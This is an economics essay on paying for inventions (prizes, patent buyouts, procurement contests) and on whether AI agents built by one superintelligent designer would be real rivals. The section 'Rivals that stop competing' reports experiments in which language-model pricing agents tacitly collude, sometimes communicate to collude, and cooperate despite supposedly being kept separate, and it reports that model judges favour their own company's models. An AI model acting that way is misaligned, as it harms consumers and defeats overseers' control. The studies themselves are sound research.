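### Who knows what an invention is worth?

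Prizes are one of three common ways to pay for inventions. An overseer can also contract with researchers or grant a patent, which gives the inventor a temporary monopoly. Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared the three by asking who knows the value of an invention and who knows its cost. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit him with the first formal treatment of the problem.

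| Method | What the overseer needs to know | Main source of waste |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Value and cost | Researchers may do too little or study what interests them |
| Prize | Value | Several teams may pay for the same discovery |
| Patent | Neither | High prices exclude some buyers, and rivals spend money inventing around the patent |

Suppose an invention would be worth 100 to society if everyone could use it at cost. With a patent, the inventor might earn 50 and buyers might gain 25, while the other 25 is lost because high prices keep some buyers away. If the research costs 80, nobody will do it for a patent, but a prize of 100 will attract someone. The overseer doesn't need to know the cost, because researchers who would have to spend more than the prize will stay away. If it does know the cost, it can hire one team for 80 and prevent duplication.

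Suppose the overseer is wrong and the invention is worth only 30. The prize of 100 will still attract researchers, who will spend 80 on something worth 30. A patent would bring in only 15, so nobody would spend the 80. Patents therefore have an advantage when inventors know more than the overseer about what people want. A superintelligent singleton might know the value of a malaria vaccine well enough to use a prize, but it would not know the value of an invention it had never thought of.

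### Asking rivals for the price

An overseer can try to estimate an invention's value from what people would bid to own it. Kremer (1998), in *Patent Buyouts*, proposed that governments auction patents and use the bids to estimate their private value. The government would multiply that value by a fixed markup, offer the inventor the result, and usually make the invention free for all to use. It would sell a few patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder, to give bidders a reason to bid honestly. Kremer estimated that inventions are typically worth at least twice as much to society as to their owners, so a markup of two would be cautious.

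If firms bid 50 for a patent, for example, the government would offer the inventor 100. Buyers would no longer pay monopoly prices, and rivals would no longer waste money inventing around the patent. Inventors could refuse the offer and keep their patents, which protects them from a government that offers too little.

Kremer thought collusion might be the main problem. Suppose the government sells one patent in ten and charges the winner its own bid. A firm that values a patent at 50 but bids 80 would overpay by 30 one time in ten, an expected loss of 3. If the government paid inventors twice the winning bid, the inventor would receive 160 instead of 100. Any secret payment between 3 and 60 from the inventor to the firm would leave both better off.

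A singleton with good surveillance could catch many such bribes. It would still need bidding firms that expected to make money from customers and did not share their plans with one another. Kremer's method uses a market to find a price, so it can replace the patent monopoly but not the market.

Governments have occasionally bought patents without an auction. In 1839 the French state bought Louis Daguerre's photographic process for annual pensions of 6,000 francs to him and 4,000 to his partner, and let the public use it in most countries. Within months his manual appeared in a dozen languages, and others soon improved his lenses and chemistry.

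Eli Whitney fared worse. In 1802 South Carolina agreed to pay him $50,000 for the rights to his cotton gin in that state. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid and had him arrested, although a new legislature reversed this in 1804. Once an inventor has done the work, the buyer can get it without paying.

### Longitude and the desert race

The British Parliament tried to avoid such disputes in 1714 by stating in advance what would win its longitude prize. Sailors could not work out how far east or west they were, so Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree, with smaller rewards for less accurate ones. Many experts expected the solution to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, built a watch that kept time at sea. The half-degree limit allowed an error of two minutes, and on a voyage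 to Barbados in 1764 the watch was off by about 39 seconds.

The judges did not give Harrison the full prize, because they doubted that one watch, which had taken him years to make, was a practical method for a whole navy. In 1765 Parliament offered him half the money if he explained how the watch worked and the rest once other people could make copies. Nevil Maskelyne, who favoured a rival method based on the moon, joined the judges that year and later reported unfavourably on the watch. Harrison received the first half, and Parliament voted him another £8,750 in 1773, when he was 80, after he appealed to the king.

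Kremer cites the affair as a warning that unclear rules can expose an inventor to expropriation even when a prize has been announced, though he notes that some historians sympathise more with the judges. The judges had reason to question whether the method was practical, as the original law required, since the first good copy cost about £450. The contest let an outsider succeed with an approach most experts doubted, but its overseers added conditions after he had met the accuracy standard.

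The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, chose a result that was easier to judge. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle completed a 142-mile desert course fastest within a time limit. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best travelled a little over seven miles. DARPA awarded no prize and offered $2 million for a second race in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five of the 23 finalists completed the course, and Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours.

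DARPA did not have to decide whether cameras, lasers or better software deserved more funding. But no one can say how much of the progress came from the prize, because no similar group of engineers was working without one. Many teams also relied on universities and corporate sponsors for money and equipment. A singleton that wanted similar contests would have to leave people with resources of their own, or pay for entries before it knew which were good.

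### A prize paid by the dose

A prize can also depend on whether people use an invention. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children in poor countries. Manufacturers whose vaccines met a published standard would receive $7 a dose at first, but had to keep supplying vaccine afterward for no more than $3.50 a dose. Unlike a single payment for an invention, the scheme paid firms only if countries ordered the vaccine, and it gave firms a reason to build factories.

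*Prizes vs Patents*, a reference page, treats the commitment as the modern field test of this approach, but what it achieved is disputed. The first two suppliers, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer, already had suitable vaccines in late development when donors pledged the money in 2007, so the commitment can't have contributed much to their invention. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières complained that donors were paying too much to companies that earned large profits from the same vaccines in rich countries. The first supplier from a developing country, the Serum Institute of India, did not qualify until the end of 2019, and then offered a vaccine for about $2 a dose.

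Supporters point out that the vaccine's coverage in the poorer countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner than it did for rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. That is reasonable evidence that the money sped up supply, though the two vaccines differed in other ways and rotavirus vaccine had production problems of its own. The scheme is therefore much easier to defend as a way to expand production than as a way to get something invented.

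### Rival bureaus with one customer

The Soviet Union held contests among aircraft designers for decades, although it had abolished nearly all private industry. Its design bureaus, led by people such as Mikoyan, Sukhoi, Yakovlev and Lavochkin, built prototypes to meet the state's requirements. The state tested them and told its factories which to produce. In the late 1940s Mikoyan's MiG-15 beat other jet fighters, including Lavochkin's La-15. Soviet factories built about 13,000 MiG-15s and only 235 La-15s.

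The United States has used similar contests, so an aircraft industry can have one main customer outside communism too. In 1991, after test flights of two competing prototypes, the US Air Force chose Lockheed's design, which became the F-22. Fullerton and colleagues report that estimates at the time put the production contract at more than $90 billion.

Losing had consequences in the Soviet system too, but the state could reverse them. It closed Sukhoi's bureau in 1949 and reopened it in 1953. When three bureaus competed in the early 1970s to design an answer to the American F-15, Sukhoi won, but the state also gave Mikoyan a lighter fighter to develop. Giving work to both may have been sensible, because it kept two experienced teams together for later contests.

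The bureaus were also less independent than their number suggests. They relied on the same central institute for aerodynamic research, which is one reason Sukhoi's Su-27 and Mikoyan's MiG-29 look so alike. A designer who disagreed with the institute or the air force could not take an aircraft to another customer.

Foreign competition helped keep standards high in the contests, because Soviet officials could ignore a domestic loser's complaints more easily than they could ignore an American fighter. After Sukhoi's first prototype flew in 1977, analysis suggested that it would be inferior to the F-15, and the bureau redesigned it almost completely. Aircraft were also a favourable case for central planning because engineers understood the basic physics, as Maskin and Xu's comparison with Soviet computers suggests. Rivalry under one buyer can therefore produce excellent machines, but this evidence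 comes from a well-understood field in which the buyer faced a dangerous foreign rival.

### Questions nobody had asked

In all these cases, the organiser knew what it wanted before the contest began, but the answer could still be a surprise. In 1418 Florence held a contest for a way to build its cathedral's dome. After deliberating for more than a year, the organisers chose the design of Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. A contest can therefore easily meet Hayek's requirement that the organiser not know the result beforehand, but nobody could have won this one by inventing something unrelated to domes.

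Markets can reward such inventions because customers don't have to describe what they want in advance. No agency had offered a prize for an electronic spreadsheet before VisiCalc went on sale in 1979. Hundreds of thousands of people bought it after seeing what it could do with their accounts. An overseer could offer a prize for the most useful new product of any kind, but that prize would have no measurable standard like DARPA's finish line, so contestants would have to guess what the judges would admire.

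Markets often miss good inventions too. Daguerre tried to sell the details of his photographic process for 200,000 francs, or by subscription at 1,000 francs each, and failed. The French state paid him after François Arago, a politician and scientist, argued that it should. No contest had offered a prize for photography, but the government recognised its value once it existed.

### Could a superintelligence judge afterwards?

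A superintelligent singleton might routinely do what France did for Daguerre. It could promise to examine whatever people produced, estimate the benefit and pay accordingly. Unlike the organizers of ordinary contests, it would not have to describe inventions beforehand. It would probably also be a far better judge than Harrison's judges were.

Inventors, however, have to decide whether to start before they know what the judge will decide. Suppose an invention costs 40 to attempt, works half the time and is worth 100 if it works. The expected benefit is 50, so it is worth attempting. If the judge pays successful inventors their costs plus a small profit, say 45, an inventor expects only 22.5 and will not start. The reward has to be at least 80, which may look excessive to a judge who sees only that the successful attempt cost 40. A good judge would understand this, but inventors must also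 believe that the judge will still pay for their risks once it has the invention, and better judgement alone does not solve that commitment problem.

It can also take a long time to learn what an invention is worth. In 1841, William Fox Talbot patented a photographic process that made prints from negatives. Photographers abandoned it in favour of Daguerre's, perhaps partly because Talbot charged high fees. About twenty years later, a new process that also used negatives became the basis of the photography that followed. A prize judge in the 1840s could easily have awarded Talbot too little. A singleton could make further payments as it learned more, but Talbot would have needed money in the meantime. Investors could advance that money if they had their own funds and were free to back work that the singleton did not yet value.

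The singleton could also base its payments on what people used and how much they were willing to pay. *Prizes and Patents Using Market Signals to Provide Incentives for Innovations* shows in a theoretical model that prizes based on such signals can produce the efficient amount of innovation, provided the inventor cannot manipulate them. If inventors can bribe people or secretly buy back their own products, patents become necessary. A superintelligence could be especially useful here because it might detect fraud that a human agency would miss.

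But sales are informative only if people can choose between products and spend their own money. If the singleton decided which products reached the shops, it would be measuring its own earlier decisions. It could therefore replace many patents with prizes to make inventions cheaper, but it would have to leave users free to choose and let people raise money for ideas it had not yet judged.

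## Are agents that share one designer's values really rivals?

A singleton that wanted more contestants could create thousands of AI agents, give each one a laboratory or a firm, and have them compete for prizes or customers. But because one designer would have made them all, they might not really be rivals.

That depends on what they share. Agents may have the same final goals, which are the things they want for their own sake. They may have the same payoffs, so that whatever helps one in a contest helps the others. They may also think the same way, so that they notice the same clues and make the same mistakes. Agents can share one of these without the others. Two lawyers on opposite sides of a trial may both want justice and have studied under the same teachers, but only one can win. A geologist and a pilot searching for a lost climber succeed or fail together, but they think about the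 search differently.

### One goal, separate trials

*Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1958) studies groups whose members all want the same thing. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. The theory covers how to divide the decisions and information among them and what rules they should then follow.

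A team can gain from running separate trials. Suppose an invention is worth 100, and two agents can each test a different method of making it. Each test costs 20 and has an independent 40% chance of working. After costs, one test gains 20 on average and two gain 24, so the team should run both. A third test would add less than it cost.

Now suppose each agent can inspect its own method first. Half the time the method looks good, and half the time it looks bad. A method that looks good will work seven times in ten, and one that looks bad will work one time in ten. If each agent runs its test only when its own method looks good, the team gains about 38 instead of 24. The agents don't have to tell each other what they saw, because knowing wouldn't change either one's decision.

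Independent firms might do worse here. If the prize for the invention is 100, firms that succeed split it, and none has advance information, four firms will enter. Each expects to win slightly more than the 20 it spends, but their combined expected gain after spending is only 7. The firms also have reason to hide their failures from one another, so they may repeat each other's failed tests.

The economist Theodore Groves points out that a standard team has no incentive problem, because its members have no conflict of interest. That would remove several problems that managed competition has when the competitors are people. A team member with a slow project would report it and stop, whereas the proposers in the Dewatripont-Maskin model keep quiet and hope for a rescue. A factory manager on a team would not hold down output to avoid a higher target.

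Team members have no reason to fight for their own survival. An inventor whose firm is about to close may keep working on a method that everyone else has abandoned, and is occasionally right to do so. A team member would give up as soon as the evidence seemed to favour another method. Members of Radner's teams also share their beliefs, so they would tend to give up at the same time.

### When rivals have the same owners

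Companies with the same investors are a human example of rivals with partly shared payoffs. Suppose an airline could earn 10 more by cutting its fares, but this would make a competitor lose 15. Someone who owned shares only in the first airline would want the cut, but a fund that owned 5% of each would be better off without it. The fund would gain 0.5 from the first airline and lose 0.75 from the second.

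*Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) studies airlines in the United States, where a few large funds hold shares in most of the big carriers. When common ownership on a route increased, fares on that route tended to rise. This was still true when the analysis used only the ownership changes caused by a merger of two large asset managers, which had little to do with any particular route. The main estimates put fares roughly 3% to 7% higher than they would have been with separate owners.

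Common ownership could raise fares without any fund asking an airline to raise them. Schmalz later worked out another possible mechanism, managers' pay, with Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer and Mireia Giné. An owner of one airline wants to pay its managers for beating the others, but an owner of all of them has less reason to do so, because part of what one airline gains comes from the others in the portfolio. Managers whose pay depends less on results may work less hard to cut costs and win customers.

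Researchers dispute whether common ownership affects fares at all, and by how much. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, object to the original study's measure of common ownership, which combines data on who owns each airline with the airlines' shares of the passengers on a route. Market shares can move with fares for many reasons, so the measure could be correlated with fares even if ownership made no difference. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu reply that this criticism relies on an invalid placebo test, and that changes in ownership predict changes in fares once a test properly separates them from changes in market share.

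*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares rose when the same investors owned more of several airlines, but fell when airlines' owners also held more shares in other industries. The fall makes sense if those industries benefit from cheap flights. Ownership by the three largest fund companies, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, was associated with lower fares, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the original argument.

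A singleton that owned every firm would be the extreme case of common ownership. If it also cared about passengers, it would not want high fares, but the way it paid managers could still weaken their incentives. It would gain nothing when one of its airlines took customers from another without serving them better, so it might see little reason to reward managers for winning customers, and lose the effort that such rewards produce.

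### Ten agents that think like four

Shared ways of thinking cause a different problem, which affects teams and rivals alike. Suppose ten agents each propose a design, and the quality of the designs varies around an average in the usual bell-shaped way. If the designs are independent, the best of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean. If they are correlated, they tend to be good or bad together. With a correlation of ρ between any two designs, the advantage of the best one falls to

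1.54 × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.6, the best of ten designs averages about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than the 1.03 expected from the best of four independent agents. At a correlation of 0.9, the best of ten averages about 0.49, less than the 0.56 expected from the better of two independent agents.

Correlated errors are even more harmful when an overseer averages its agents' opinions, for example to forecast demand. The average of ten independent forecasts has 10% of the error variance of a single forecast. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average has 64% of that variance, and even a million agents could not reduce it below 60%. The overseer may also become too confident because so many forecasts broadly agree.

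### Do language models think alike?

Today's language models come from competing companies, so they should be more varied than the agents of a single designer. Even so, they often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, they would have agreed a third of the time by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

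Agreement of 60% is not the same as the correlation of 0.6 in the example above. It could mean that two models share a mistake 40% of the time and otherwise pick at random among the three wrong answers, since 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6. Some of the agreement may come from questions with one very tempting wrong answer, or from errors in the answer key, where good models would be right to agree.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This suggests that better agents will not automatically be more independent.

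Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who used language models to screen job applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, since every employer was filling the same kind of post. Still, an inventor who applied to 20 funding bodies would have far fewer than 20 independent chances if similar models assessed the applications.

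Using one model to judge the others does not solve the problem. In the same study, models acting as judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted mistakes they would have made too. They tended to overrate models from their own company the most. This is a good reason to let results or users decide who wins.

Multiple-choice questions have one right answer, so they cannot show whether models would give different answers when many are possible. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models. The average similarity in meaning between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. Two models from one company wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success.

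In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this study used too weak a baseline: answers to unrelated requests, which have little in common. Answers to the same request share a subject and format, so they can score as highly similar even when they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs had a similarity above 0.8, which the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. However, nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be.

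Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics in Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, where 80.5% of the metaphors for it included a river. Many of the remaining answers used less common images, and changing the instructions reliably made the answers more varied. An overseer could therefore get some variety just by asking for it. It might not get independent judgement the same way, since agents could express different ideas and still overlook the same flaw in all of them.

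### Rivals that stop competing

Agents with separate payoffs may also find that they do better by not competing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents based on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The economists told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit but did not tell it to cooperate, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Both agents soon charged well above the competitive price, at which neither firm gains in a single round by changing its own price. A 2026 revision reports that the results also hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

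The agents' written plans suggest one reason. The agents seldom mentioned price wars, and when they did, it was nearly always as something to avoid. When the economists inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars into an agent's plans, it set higher prices in the next round. Small differences in the instructions also affected prices. For example, agents charged less when reminded that lower prices usually bring more sales.

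*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with the model DeepSeek-R1 in which high prices were much less stable when the sellers differed in certain ways.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one focused on immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
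| One larger and one smaller language model | 21% |
| Three alike | 36% |
| Four alike | 11% |
| Five alike | 3% |

Differences in aims, information or basic method weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

Buying agents from different companies may not be enough either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated markets of four sellers, using cheap models from four companies, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the sellers captured. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79% and four copies of Google's Gemini 72%, but two of each captured 92%. When the market included all four companies' models, the sellers captured only about 2%. This last result is encouraging but uncertain, because results varied widely between runs and the difference from single-model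 markets is not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

An overseer can change this behaviour by controlling what the agents see and do. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents that set a price every round and saw their rivals' full price history could keep prices high. Agents that revised their pricing only occasionally, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. Telling agents not to collude may achieve less. Lee describes an experiment in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a written prohibition did not.

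These are very simple markets, and more realistic ones give agents more ways to cooperate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business simulations, in which models communicated with each other to collude. Customers who also use AI agents may not be able to correct the problem. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research in which sellers and their host platform separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, harming consumers without any agreement.

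### Copies that do compete

Copies can still be real rivals. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven simpler learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller won every customer. When each program played against a copy of itself, six eventually brought prices down to near cost, although some took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more. The seventh kept prices close to the maximum.

Copies compete most reliably in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess is such a game, but competition between two sellers is not, because both can profit from high prices at their customers' expense. Programs have become extremely strong at games such as chess and Go through self-play, which means learning by playing against themselves.

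The best-known large example is AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built in 2019 to play the strategy game StarCraft II. An agent that trains only against its current self can go round in circles, as when a rock-paper-scissors player learns to beat rock, then paper, then scissors, and forgets how to beat rock. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaStar in a league of agents. The main agents tried to beat all the others, including frozen copies of earlier agents. Other agents, called exploiters, only had to find weaknesses, either in the current main agents or across the whole league, and did not need to be good all-round players. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

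DeepMind had a single aim, but it gave its agents opposed rewards because that served the aim better. To keep the agents different, it first trained them all to imitate human games, then repeatedly reset the exploiters to that starting point so that they could develop in new directions. Without human games to learn from, the agents did far worse.

Later systems have relied less on leagues. DeepMind's DeepNash learned the board game Stratego in 2022 by playing against itself, without using records of human games. Researchers have since applied self-play to language models. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model set and solved programming problems, and earned rewards for problems that were neither trivial nor impossible. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained a model on simple two-player games against itself, and reported that the model's mathematical reasoning improved. In each case a single model took both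 roles, so opposed payoffs can be useful even when the rivals think exactly alike.

Unlike most real contests, the games had clear rules and automatic scoring, and the players lost nothing by working harder. In the Tullock contest with ten rivals, all ten would gain if they all halved their effort. Agents that think alike might well realise this and hold back without communicating. The overseer would also have to keep the agents separate, since METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly separate AI agents had cooperated.

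AlphaStar's agents also had no purpose beyond the reward they received, but an agent that fully shared a singleton's final goals might treat its reward as part of a role. Suppose two such agents are competing to design a bridge, and one decides that the other's design is better. An ordinary rival would keep trying to overtake it, but this agent would withdraw and offer to help. That saves effort if the agent is right about the designs. If it is wrong, the singleton loses a design that might have won.

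### Which benefits need opposed aims?

Opposed payoffs are most useful for getting effort from people or agents who would rather do something else. The members of a team share a goal, so they would work without opposed payoffs, and a member with a worse method would willingly step aside. A singleton whose agents really shared its goals could therefore do without much of the pressure that makes competition unpleasant, though the human part of its economy would still need some.

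Opposed payoffs also help to find hidden faults. An agent rewarded for making a design work may stop looking for flaws once the design seems good enough, but one rewarded for breaking it, as AlphaStar's exploiters were, will keep looking. The attacker must also think differently enough from the designer to see what the designer missed.

Different final goals matter most in setting prices, which requires both sellers who gain by undercutting one another and buyers with wants of their own. Agents that all have the singleton's goals could trade forever without revealing what people want, because they would value each product as the singleton did. Only customers who are free to disagree with the singleton can supply that information.

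The search for new inventions depends mainly on varied methods, and rewarding agents for beating each other will not help much if they all try the same thing. If a singleton gave every agent its best current theory, each agent would probably become more accurate, but they would all become more alike. In the example with ten designs, independent agents could be worse on average by about 0.57 standard deviations and still produce an equally good best design. To keep its agents independent, the singleton might have to let some of them work from theories it believed were wrong.

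## Can one decision-maker sincerely fund ideas it thinks are worse?

A decision-maker can sincerely pay to try an idea that now looks worse, in order to learn whether it is better. This is called exploration. Suppose a known method pays 1 every year. A new method has a 30% chance of paying 2 every year and otherwise pays nothing, and a one-year trial will show which. On average the new method is worth only 0.6 a year. But the decision-maker can return to the known method if the trial fails, so it risks only one year's income for a chance to gain an extra 1 every year for ever.

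Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on patience. Let δ be the value today of receiving 1 next year.

| δ | Always use the known method | Try the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 25.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 |

With these payoffs, the trial is worthwhile if the new method's chance of working is at least

(1 − δ) / (2 − δ)

This is one in three when δ is 0.5, about 5% when it is 0.95 and about 1% when it is 0.99. A singleton that expected to last a very long time could therefore sincerely fund ideas it thought would almost certainly fail.

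### How a careful experimenter can go wrong

Most trials are less conclusive than this one. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shop that does not know how well its product will sell at different prices and can learn about a price only by charging it. The paper shows that even a shop following the best possible strategy may settle on the worse price for good. After some bad luck, the better price no longer looks worth another try, and once the shop stops charging it, the shop gets no new evidence that could correct the mistake.

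The same thing can happen with the new method. Suppose a good method pays 3 two times in three and nothing otherwise, so it still averages 2, while a bad one never pays. If δ is 0.95, a firm should give up if the first two trials pay nothing, because the chance that the method is good has then fallen from 30% to 4.5%, and another trial is worthwhile only if that chance is above 6.8%. But a good method will fail its first two trials one time in nine, and the firm will then never learn that it was good.

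When many firms experiment separately, their luck varies, and some will probably keep the better method. Under a singleton, one unlucky series of trials could leave everyone with the worse method. On the other hand, a singleton can test a method on a small scale and then use it everywhere if it works. If it runs its trials on 1% of the economy, a failure does a hundredth as much damage, but almost all the benefit of a success remains.

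| Who decides | Failures before giving up | Chance of abandoning a good method |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that gives the method a 30% chance | 2 | 1 in 9 |
| A firm that gives the method a 90% chance | 5 | 1 in 243 |
| A singleton that gives it a 30% chance and tests it on 1% of the economy | 6 | 1 in 729 |

In this example, a sceptical singleton persists longer than an enthusiastic firm. But it would never test a method to which it initially gave less than about a 1 in 1,300 chance, so if it was wrong about those odds, it would get no evidence to correct them.

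### Paying for several methods at once

A funder that cannot tell which of several methods is best can start them all, as Arrow advised. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a RAND memorandum, Nelson recommended that the US Air Force do this when it wanted a large technical advance, was very unsure how to achieve it, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. Nelson thought it might even be sensible to develop several complete systems and test them before choosing one. The Air Force was by then moving towards choosing among drawings instead.

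Delay can also make it worth funding several methods at once. Suppose there are four methods, each with a one-in-four chance of working. Each takes a year and costs 10 to try, and success is worth 100. If delay does no harm, trying one method a year until something works brings in about 41 after costs, compared with 28 for trying all four in the first year. But if the value of success halves with each year of delay, trying them in turn brings in only about 12, while trying all four in the first year still brings in 28. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, also found that it is worth funding more approaches at once when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed.

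Because a singleton has no rivals, it would often have no reason to hurry and might reasonably try methods one at a time. This would save money, but the singleton would usually stop at the first method that worked, even if an untried one would have worked better.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, hurried because its leaders feared that Germany would succeed first. In 1942 they did not know how best to make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, so they backed three ways of separating the right kind of uranium and two types of reactor for making plutonium. They dropped one separation method, the centrifuge, late that year and added another, thermal diffusion, in 1944. The three methods then in use ended up working in sequence, each enriching the uranium further. That uranium went into the Hiroshima bomb, and plutonium from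 the reactors went into the Nagasaki bomb.

One overseer can therefore pay for several methods at once without believing in all of them. The project had a single clear goal, though, and took each method seriously from the start. The Americans gave up on the centrifuge, which is now the main way of enriching uranium. Its modern form owes much to captured German and Austrian scientists who worked on it for a different government, the Soviet Union's, after the war.

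### One judge or many

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with a "polyarchy", where any one of several decision-makers can approve it. Suppose each reviewer approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3, and reviewers make their mistakes independently. The last two columns use the payoffs from the earlier screening example: 10 of 100 ideas are good and earn 14 each, while a bad one loses 1 if the funder stops it after a trial and 2 otherwise.

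| Rule | Good ideas approved | Bad ideas approved | Gain if the funder stops bad projects | Gain if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two reviewers must approve | 64% | 9% | 81.5 | 73.4 |
| Either of two reviewers may approve | 96% | 51% | 88.5 | 42.6 |
| Two of three reviewers must approve | 90% | 22% | 106.0 | 86.6 |

Letting either reviewer approve is better than requiring both only if the funder can stop bad projects. This fits Qian and Xu's finding that funders with soft budgets rely on screening. The committee of three does best here, but the table leaves out the cost of the extra reviews. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh that cost against the benefits of more careful evaluation, and work out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require.

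Committees do much worse with ideas that most experts dismiss. Suppose a reviewer recognises a good but strange idea only one time in five. A panel of three that decides by majority will approve only 10% of such ideas. If any one of ten reviewers can approve an idea, 89% will get through, but so will 97% of the bad ideas. An overseer can use such an open rule only if trials cost little and failed projects actually end.

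The reviewers' approvals must also be final. If either of two reviewers can approve an idea, 96% of good ideas get through, but only 77% do if an equally accurate overseer can then veto them. Using copies of one reviewer wouldn't help either, since two reviewers with perfectly correlated errors would approve 80% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones under either rule.

Centralisation also affects the quality of the judges. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, find that the quality of managers varies more over time when one authority appoints them. A singleton run by people could judge very well for long periods and then very badly for long periods.

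### Why science needs unpopular theories

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines something close to a singleton for science, a "philosopher-monarch" who can see exactly how well the evidence supports each theory and can tell every scientist what to work on. If one theory were only slightly better supported than another, the monarch would not want every scientist to work on the leading one. That would waste effort, because the twentieth scientist on a theory usually adds less than the first. It would also leave nobody to notice if the other theory was right.

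Kitcher works out the best division for two methods of solving a problem, assuming that at most one will succeed. Let p₁ and p₂ be their chances of success with unlimited staff, *N* the number of scientists, and *k* a measure of how quickly extra scientists help. If each new scientist adds less than the one before, the number who should use the more promising method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

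Suppose the chances are 0.6 and 0.2, and *k* is 0.1, so that ten scientists achieve about 63% of what a method could achieve with unlimited staff. A community of ten should all use the better method. A community of 20 should put about five people on the other, which raises the chance of success from 52% to 54%, and a community of 100 should divide almost evenly, 55 to 45. A rich singleton would therefore have more reason than a small laboratory to support unpopular methods. But Kitcher also considers methods that yield little until enough people work on them, and a token team would achieve little with those.

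None of this requires scientists to disagree. Kitcher separates believing a theory from pursuing it, and his monarch could ask some scientists to pursue the theory that everyone thought inferior. In his historical examples, though, the people who kept working on unpopular theories believed in them. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit went on developing the theory of continental drift. Joseph Priestley defended the idea that burning releases a substance called phlogiston long after nearly every other chemist had rejected it. Du Toit was largely right and Priestley was wrong, but Kitcher thinks science benefited from the persistence of both.

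The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2010) modelled why stubbornness can help. In his model, scientists choose the method that currently looks best and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. Groups with fewer connections settled on the better method more often, though more slowly, because one run of misleading results did not reach everyone at once. Very strong initial opinions had a similar effect. But when scientists had both strong opinions and few connections, the group could remain divided indefinitely.

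In the earlier example, if two laboratories pool their results and stop after two failures in total, they will abandon a good method one time in nine. If they work separately and each stops after two failures of its own, both will abandon it only one time in 81, but they will waste twice as many trials on a bad method. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that in such models less communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, which is also when scientists most need one another's data. A singleton could avoid this trade-off by sharing every result while paying some laboratories to continue regardless.

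The singleton could also give rival teams opposite hypotheses to test. In Nicolas Klein's model, such teams can reach the efficient amount of learning in the long run. Teams testing the same idea would be tempted to wait for one another's results, like the states in Callander and Harstad's model.

### What a sceptic's trial can miss

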